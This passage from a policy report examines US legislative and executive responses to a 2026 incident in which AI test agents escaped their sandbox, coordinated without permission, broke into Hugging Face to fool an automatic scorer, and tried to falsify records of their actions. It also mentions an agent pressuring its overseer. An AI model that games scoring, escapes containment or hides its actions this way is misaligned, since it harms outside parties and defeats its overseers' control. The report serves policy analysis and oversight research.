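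A familiar offence mattered most for deepfakes, where the crime existed before the technology. It was not essential, because legislators could still treat a chatbot's part in a suicide, which no established offence described, as a matter of protecting children online, an already well-known field.

Research on state legislatures supports this last point. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 legislators and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They found that advocates won support from both parties partly by "subsystem shopping", or attaching AI to whichever existing policy area offers the least opposition. They examined only bills that passed, so the study cannot show how often the tactic fails. They also think the opportunities for agreement have since narrowed.

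These ten cases cannot separate the four explanations statistically, because the factors tend to occur together. The cases that showed signs of misalignment lacked nearly all of these factors. None had an injured victim, and no regulator had clear authority over the behaviour. An incident in which a misaligned agent harmed a named person would better test whether officials resist the idea of misalignment itself or have only lacked a victim to act for.

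### Whether other AI laws crowded out misalignment

A legislature busy with chatbots and deepfakes might have less time for misalignment. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose warns of "moral panic" and conflicting state rules in the paper, which was published by a think tank that the technology industry supports.

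California offers the best evidence against crowding out. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243, and the Governor of California (2025) lists them next to each other among the new laws. Newsday's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that a year later Newsom approved laws to create a registry of independent AI auditors and rules for evaluating the risks of AI models, the day before he signed the children's package. But California has a full-time legislature and a senator who specialises in frontier AI, and the later laws came after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

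At the federal level, child safety has become separate from the rest of AI policy. In December 2025, President Trump told officials to draft legislation that would override many state AI laws but not state child-safety protections. A politician could therefore support strict rules on chatbots for children and oppose state rules on frontier developers without seeming inconsistent. This is a subtler kind of crowding out, in which concern about AI in general does not lead to support for rules on misalignment.

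The other laws may have helped misalignment policy in practical ways. They established that a state can require an AI company to publish its safety procedures and report on how they work, and they gave officials experience of enforcing such duties. Klobuchar called the Take It Down Act a landmark step towards rules for AI. But experience with removing images or reminding teenagers to take a break won't help a regulator much in deciding whether an AI agent deceived its developer. On this evidence, the chatbot and deepfake laws didn't displace misalignment policy where it had a determined sponsor, and they created little demand for it elsewhere.

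## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the official response

The first clear test of how officials respond when a misaligned system harms someone outside a laboratory came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using agents that were supposed to stay in a closed environment and have no contact with one another. Many of them found a way to communicate and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

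The harm was limited. The agents obtained some private data and login details from Hugging Face and used four accounts on other online services. The intrusion did not affect OpenAI's customers, and nobody was hurt.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Human error therefore played a larger part in the Anthropic incidents than in OpenAI's, where the agents had to break out.

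### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI's explanation changed within five weeks. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion an unprecedented cyber incident and said the models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. The company mentioned a need for better alignment, but mainly concluded that security and safety had to keep pace with what models can do.

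OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, treats misalignment as a cause alongside weak safeguards. It lists four patterns in the agents' behaviour:

- they cheated to get higher scores;
- they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible;
- they communicated without permission;
- they adopted goals from one another.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during the training of the main model involved. Training had rewarded some of these attempts.

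Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their findings the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent the following days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers, as the first account had said. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts. The attack gained them nothing because the scorer did not make the check they feared.

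This is an unusually clear case of misalignment by the five questions for classifying an incident. OpenAI had limited the hacking to the test, and one agent's reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope". A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. It is therefore hard to argue that the agents were just following their instructions too eagerly. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the case a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways.

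The evidence about security gives the most support to a different description. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround its public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. These figures show that ordinary precautions could probably have stopped the attack, but not that they would have changed what the models were trying to achieve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

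OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it might be the last one.

The outside investigation had its own limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their editing, but they stood by their conclusions. Their report does little to explain why OpenAI took so long to notice. By OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not realize that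 the agents' communication was significant, and the tests resumed.

### From disclosure to a Senate hearing

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. The public and policymakers therefore learned of it at almost the same time, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires. This happened largely because the victim was an outside company that detected the attack itself. The early signs in May, which only OpenAI could see, had no political effect.

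**The first bills, 21 to 23 July.** On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to establish testing of frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) notes that, before OpenAI's announcement, Warner had proposed testing by the National Security Agency. Two days after the disclosure, a White House official said that President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation.

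Also on 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. A company that defied an order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes close to defining misalignment when it defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. But the definition applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they escaped, but the bill does not settle the point. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS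 LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors nevertheless presented the bill as a response to the intrusion. The mismatch probably arose because the draft, dated 13 July, predates Hugging Face's first disclosure by three days.

A shutdown power would also have done little for Hugging Face, because someone has to notice a misbehaving agent before anyone can switch it off. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later.

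Six House members from both parties proposed a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, that week. It would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026) covers dangers that include a model evading its developer's control, but it defines risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, much as California's SB 53 does.

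On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reports that all 15 were Republicans. In the letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), they said that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. They wrote three weeks before the investigators' report and repeated the early explanation that the agents had been seeking an answer key.

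The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. Unlike a letter, a subpoena is a legal demand for information, so this was clearly an official inquiry.

On 10 August, House Democrats sent one letter to OpenAI with 29 signatures and another to Anthropic with 22. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total as 51 signatures, but fewer than 51 people signed, because Representative Greg Casar led both letters. The members asked how the agents had escaped and how the companies had monitored them. They also raised the possibility of negligence (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026).

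The same day, Casar and 18 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. As members of the minority party, they could not schedule hearings themselves. Both companies replied to the first two letters, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said on 2 September that neither had been open enough. Casar complained that OpenAI had not released its logs and that the investigation was too narrow.

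On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

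On 30 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI". Altman did not attend. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. The subject had widened beyond Hugging Face by then, and Hawley cited cyberattacks on websites of the US Commerce and Education departments, the SEC and the Australian government.

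The witnesses gave senators direct evidence of misalignment. METR's president, Chris Painter, said the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' larger effort to cheat and hide their cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, told them, "Next time, we may not be so lucky." He recommended having outsiders evaluate models throughout development and preserving people's ability to read the models' reasoning.

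By 1 October, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. According to a Taiwanese report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, and an operator would be liable if it knowingly let an agent act recklessly and cause damage. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

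The bill addresses a gap in the 1986 law, which depends on proving human intent. That is difficult when nobody told the agent to attack. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that California's attorney general had also opened an inquiry, but that nobody had filed criminal charges over the incident by 13 October. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that negligence, product-liability and consumer-protection laws might still apply, but he preferred a new law to years of what he called "confusing case law".

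### Other governments and public opinion

Britain's main contribution was evidence rather than rules. On 4 August its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. The tasks required neither action, according to the letter to OpenAI published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. In the worst reported case from the British tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

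The European Union's clearest public step was to confirm that it had received OpenAI's report about the German wiki. No government outside the United States appears to have proposed a new law because of the Hugging Face case. California had decided in August that the intrusion fell below its reporting threshold, and on 4 September legislators from California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three states had passed laws on frontier developers, yet these legislators still sought a voluntary agreement.

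It is hard to say whether the intrusion changed public opinion. Lieu's office cited a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. The office called the poll recent just two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before the disclosure. Only a repeat of the same question could show a change, and no such poll appears to have been published. If the figure is roughly right, lack of public support did not hold the Kill Switch Act back, though people can support a measure without caring enough to base their vote on it.

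### Five descriptions of the same intrusion

Officials and companies described the intrusion as misalignment, poor security, corporate wrongdoing, an argument for open models, or another event in a race with China. The table lists each American measure with the main description behind it and the measure's level on the outcome scale.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Main description | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
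| 21 July | Warner's testing bill | Security | Proposed rule |
| 23 July | White House monitoring | None stated | Attention |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Misalignment | Proposed rule |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Security, with loss of control as one risk | Proposed rule |
| 3 August | Letter from 15 attorneys general | Corporate wrongdoing | Official inquiry |
| 10 August | House Democrats' letters | Security and possible negligence | Attention |
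| 24 August | Alabama's subpoena | Corporate wrongdoing | Official inquiry |
| 29 September | Advocacy group's lawsuit | Corporate wrongdoing | Private action, not on the scale |
| 30 September | Senate hearing | Corporate wrongdoing, with testimony on misalignment | Official inquiry |
| By 1 October | AI Agent Accountability Act | Corporate wrongdoing | Proposed rule |

Corporate wrongdoing was the most common description, probably because it requires the least agreement about AI. Hawley called agents a product and summed up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". A senator can accept that without deciding whether an agent has aims. State attorneys general also have the power to pursue companies that mislead or endanger consumers, but no power to regulate a model's goals.

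Liability could still improve alignment, because a company that pays for its agents' intrusions has a reason to train them better. Hawley and Murphy's bill would count as policy on misalignment under the test used here, since it covers attacks that nobody ordered. But it covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research without entering anyone else's computer.

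Supporters of open models, including technology companies, instead treated the intrusion as evidence for wider access to AI. Hugging Face had contained the attack with the help of GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Nvidia cited this when it launched an alliance with Microsoft, Hugging Face and others to build open security tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that one company working in secret would not solve AI safety. None of the measures in the table adopted the argument for wider access.

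The argument about China mainly helped opponents of new rules. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican. Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared some of her concern. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents run freely. Neither argument depends on what happened at Hugging Face, so better evidence about the agents probably would not have settled the dispute.

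### Why bills came quickly and a statute did not

The intrusion led to proposed rules within two days and an official inquiry within two weeks. By early December, four and a half months after the disclosure, Congress had passed none of the bills. California's September laws on AI auditors and risk evaluation were probably well advanced before July. The White House also issued an executive order and announced an industry accord at the end of September. Insiders gave public warnings that month too.

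Congress took well over a year to pass the Oil Pollution Act and the Take It Down Act, and the two-year limit for this case runs until July 2028. The lack of a statute after four and a half months is therefore weak evidence that there will never be one.

Bills appeared quickly because their sponsors had already written or planned them, but a drafted bill is not necessarily ready to pass. Sarbanes's bill had already cleared a committee when WorldCom disclosed its fraud, whereas Lieu and Moran had not yet introduced theirs when OpenAI made its disclosure. Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but members usually leave Washington in August, and they would then be campaigning for the midterm elections.

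Opposition from the White House and Republican leaders was probably the largest obstacle. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and with President Trump, who preferred what he called "morally binding" commitments from companies. Conflict between the parties explains the delay less well, because Republican attorneys general and House Democrats criticised OpenAI within a week of each other, and three of the four bills had sponsors from both parties.

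Unlike Megan Garcia, who had campaigned for California's chatbot bill, Hugging Face did not campaign for a law. Delangue thanked OpenAI for its collaboration and argued for openness. A company that loses some data and then works with the company responsible gives legislators much less reason to hurry. OpenAI also reduced the urgency by acting first, as Microsoft may have done with Sydney. It paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and required more monitoring.

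The strongest evidence that the agents had been misaligned came on 26 August, after legislators had introduced the first three bills and the attorneys general had opened their inquiry. Had it come earlier, it might have changed the content of those measures, but it is less likely to have produced a statute, because the senators who heard Painter and Hobbhahn describe the agents' behaviour in detail still disagreed about China.

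Regulators acted within weeks of the Cruise injury and the flash crash, using powers they already had, but no federal agency had comparable authority over an AI company's internal tests at the time of the Hugging Face intrusion. The nearest equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates models with the companies' consent. Its director left in July after three months. Days before OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg had reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models.

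The government did have one binding tool, export controls. In June it used them to restrict two Anthropic models because of their hacking ability, then lifted the restrictions around the end of the month. Export controls can keep a dangerous product from foreign buyers, but they are poorly suited to an unreleased model that escapes from a test inside its own developer's network.

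## Insiders' warnings and federal action from September 2026

On 8 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He reported no new accident, but wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build systems that improve themselves. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. By the end of the month, the most promising Senate bill had stalled and President Trump had signed a voluntary agreement with six companies.

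### Coxon's posts and the colleagues who agreed

The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), and gave up his equity when he left.

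Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger replied that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could come within the next few years. Within a week of Coxon's first post, several current and former employees of both companies gave similar warnings.

The resignation meets some of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. It was sudden, it concerned a possible future harm, and the public and policymakers learned of it at the same time. But it was not especially rare, because other researchers had left both companies over safety in recent years. The threatened harm would also fall on everyone, so there was no group of victims to organise as the Colgan families had.

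Testimony also gives officials a different kind of evidence than an accident does. Coxon and his colleagues could speak with authority about what people inside the companies believed and how the companies behaved. But any claim about whether AI will kill everyone is a forecast, and working at a laboratory doesn't make someone's forecast correct. The FAA's private estimate of 15 more 737 MAX crashes was also a forecast, but it was based on a known fault and an actual crash.

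### Attacks on the witnesses

People who oppose new rules can dispute the cause of an accident, and they can respond to a warning by disputing the motives or judgement of whoever gave it. AI companies had talked about the dangers of their own technology for years, and sceptics thought this was partly a way of making their products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated the charge and denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made the suspicion easier to believe.

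The accusation fits Coxon poorly, since he no longer stood to gain from a higher share price. He may have had little equity to lose after four months, but he gave up a job at one of the industry's most sought-after employers. The accusation is harder to dismiss for those who stayed, although warning that your employer's product might cause human extinction is an unusual way to promote it.

Some politicians thought he was mistaken. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, called the fears overstated. Trump went furthest, writing on 14 September that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and comparing it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Solender, 2026, *AI panic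 sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

None of these responses addressed what had happened at Hugging Face. The insiders' warning of human extinction attracted enormous attention, but it was easier for opponents to reject than the investigators' findings of 26 August. A politician could call extinction a fantasy without explaining why agents had attacked another company.

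### From momentum to standstill in 19 days

Three senators were already working on a bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had moved a milder AI bill through committee in the previous Congress. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, had been preparing AI legislation since at least the spring, when he said a package on AI and children's safety could be ready within six weeks (Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*). He then cancelled a committee session on AI planned for before the August recess, because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He did not reinstate it after the July intrusion.

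Coxon's warning seemed to change that. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Reuters obtained the terms under discussion, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises:

- Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
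- The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- The federal law would override state laws on AI.

A power to block releases would have gone well beyond anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It is less clear how much the bill would have addressed misalignment. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which mostly involve people misusing AI. A general duty of care could cover a model that evades its developer's control, but the senators had not published the bill's text.

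The disagreements returned within a day. Klobuchar insisted that companies work with government experts to test and verify their models. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She publicly called for independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Republicans wanted industry to have a large role in setting the standard. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Thune said on 15 September that he would see whether the bill "gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day.

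Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance of Congress acting before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Republican Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass a simpler bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat. The bill would have required a "kill switch" controlled by companies, while Lieu and Moran's bill would let the government order a shutdown. Kennedy thought anything broader would be impossible before the election and probably for the rest of the year.

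On 29 September, 19 days after the report of momentum, Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The House had even less time, with four working days left before a six-week recess, and Johnson used them for a narrow bill on data centres. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of AI companies, and he warned that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Some members of his party wanted Congress to do more. The day after Coxon's resignation, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, had called for a special session of Congress on AI.

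Sarbanes's accounting bill had already cleared committee when WorldCom's disclosure revived it, but AI negotiators were still arguing over who would test the models when attention peaked.

### An older bill and the "rogue AI agent swarms"

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, already had a written bill, which they had introduced in September 2025, before the intrusion and the warnings. The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control. In mid-September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote.

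Their letter helps show what the warnings contributed. They wrote it a week after Coxon's resignation, when the subject was dominating Congress, but in the passage Solender quotes they argued from the incidents rather than the insiders' predictions. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do.

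So the bill dated from 2025 and the argument for it came from the summer's incidents, while the warnings probably provided the opportunity. Other members promoted remedies they already favoured. Ted Lieu again pushed his kill-switch bill, while his co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, urged caution because "we need AI to flourish". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

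Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu had pitched the same idea privately to House Democratic leaders. Some members worried that the committee would intrude on existing ones. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported it, even though Coxon's warning had prompted the proposal, because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI in depth.

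### From "hoax" to an accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling AI takeover a hoax, Trump signed an AI safety agreement called the "Accord on Super Intelligence" with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cruz and Klobuchar's talks were reported to have stalled the same day. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it concerned a new government website that uses AI.

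On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) reports that its stated purpose was to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The task force therefore has to promote the industry as well as supervise it.

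The original accord set no dates for its four commitments. On 3 December the SI Force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines given in the White House's statement.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.

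By 31 January 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

Nothing says when the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The SI Force has obtained these commitments by agreement. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) notes that the accord is non-binding and does not make clear what would happen to a company that broke it. Trump has some means of applying pressure. In September he said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and in June his administration used export controls against two Anthropic models. Ignoring public promises may also be risky for companies, because state attorneys general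 can pursue businesses that mislead consumers.

The accord resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also relied on internal controls, outside auditors and independent directors. Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, would know that system well. But the December 2026 commitments include no equivalent of the act's oversight board or its limits on auditors' consulting work, so a company chooses and pays its own examiner, and no regulator checks the examiner's work.

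The wording does address misalignment. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, the companies' controls are to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models do not gain access to computer systems "in unexpected ways". This nearly describes what OpenAI's agents did in July. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's, notes that the signatories have not yet fully defined the "critical areas". A company could define them narrowly enough to leave out most of what its agents do.

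The December meeting also covered recent discoveries by AI companies that had raised fears about encryption. The White House used the occasion to repeat its view that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Those fears, as well as the events of the summer, might therefore have contributed to the deadlines.

The White House changed its tone a great deal, from ridicule to asking companies to monitor alignment, but changed its legal position much less. In September Trump opposed having Congress restrict AI companies, and Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves. A voluntary accord is consistent with both positions. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, which would reverse its position. By early December it had not done so, and the accord does not count as a binding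 rule on the outcome scale.

### The midterms and the unfinished bills

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted new AI laws. Investors still seemed to expect consequences, and technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote.

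The result matters mainly because it changes who decides what Congress votes on. Johnson will lose the power to keep AI bills off the House floor, and Cantwell would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee. In September many Democrats were already describing AI as a task for 2027, and Representative Joe Morelle wanted it to be a top priority of the next Congress. But a controversial bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

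The FRONTIER Act had the most developed text of the broader proposals. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, in addition to the independent audits described earlier. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among some Democrats and AI safety advocates. Trahan called it "just the start" and argued that the Commerce Department should oversee AI safety in public, instead of leaving it to intelligence and defence agencies. Clayton's appointment moved oversight toward those agencies.

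Specialists were already discussing external audits, the central remedy in the White House accord, before the intrusion. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described an earlier proposal, known as GAAIA, that would have made developers hire licensed outside auditors. These auditors would have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks, not just whether it followed its own rules. The draft did not force companies to accept the auditors' advice. Nothing shows that the White House took the idea of external audits from this bill.

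Anthropic also tried to shape the legislation. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the company's draft bill leaked in October and that the reaction put Anthropic, known for promoting safety, on the defensive. A developer that proposes rules for itself invites suspicion that it chose ones it can easily meet. Because the best-known warnings had come from Anthropic's staff, the leak may also have made it easier to portray those warnings as part of a lobbying campaign, even though Coxon had left in protest.

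By early December Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Any bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The two-year period for judging the effect of the September warnings ends in September 2028, so almost all of the remaining time falls in the next Congress.

### Warnings, the intrusion or politics

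The insiders' warnings may have been enough by themselves to cause the federal response, or they may have worked because the July intrusion had already made the danger believable. Politicians and companies may also have acted mainly for electoral or commercial reasons and used the warnings as an opportunity.

The timing suggests that the warnings played a large role. When Coxon posted, Congress had known about the intrusion for seven weeks and the investigators' report had been public for 13 days. The rush of statements began immediately afterwards. Sanders explicitly relied on testimony, saying that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger.

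But earlier resignations over safety do not seem to have produced anything similar. The intrusion is an obvious possible explanation for the difference. The Associated Press mentioned the summer's incidents in its report on Coxon's resignation, Hawley and Blumenthal cited rogue agents, and the White House's December wording describes unexpected access to computer systems, not extinction. These are only three texts, though, and AI had also become much more capable and prominent since the earlier resignations. Coxon's posts may also have reached far more people.

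Politics explains some of the details better. Democrats could blame Republican leaders for inaction without passing anything themselves. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the election, which let him show concern about AI while opposing legislation. Voters may already have been receptive. Months earlier, a poll by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had suggested that voters in key swing districts would prefer a ban on AI development to no regulation, according to Hashim's *The end of voluntary pauses*. But industry-funded political groups gave candidates a reason to stay quiet. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* predicted that these groups would campaign against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53.

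Electoral motives are a less convincing explanation for the initial surge. If AI was seldom the main campaign issue, few candidates could have expected it to decide their races. Republicans such as Luna and Hawley also spoke up against their leaders' wishes.

| Explanation | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings alone | Dozens of members reacted within three days | Earlier resignations had no comparable effect |
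| The warnings after the intrusion | Hawley and Blumenthal's argument; the White House's wording on access to systems | Many other things had changed since the earlier resignations |
| Electoral and industry politics | Promises for 2027; the timing and voluntary form of the accord | Some Republicans defied their leaders; AI was rarely the main campaign issue |

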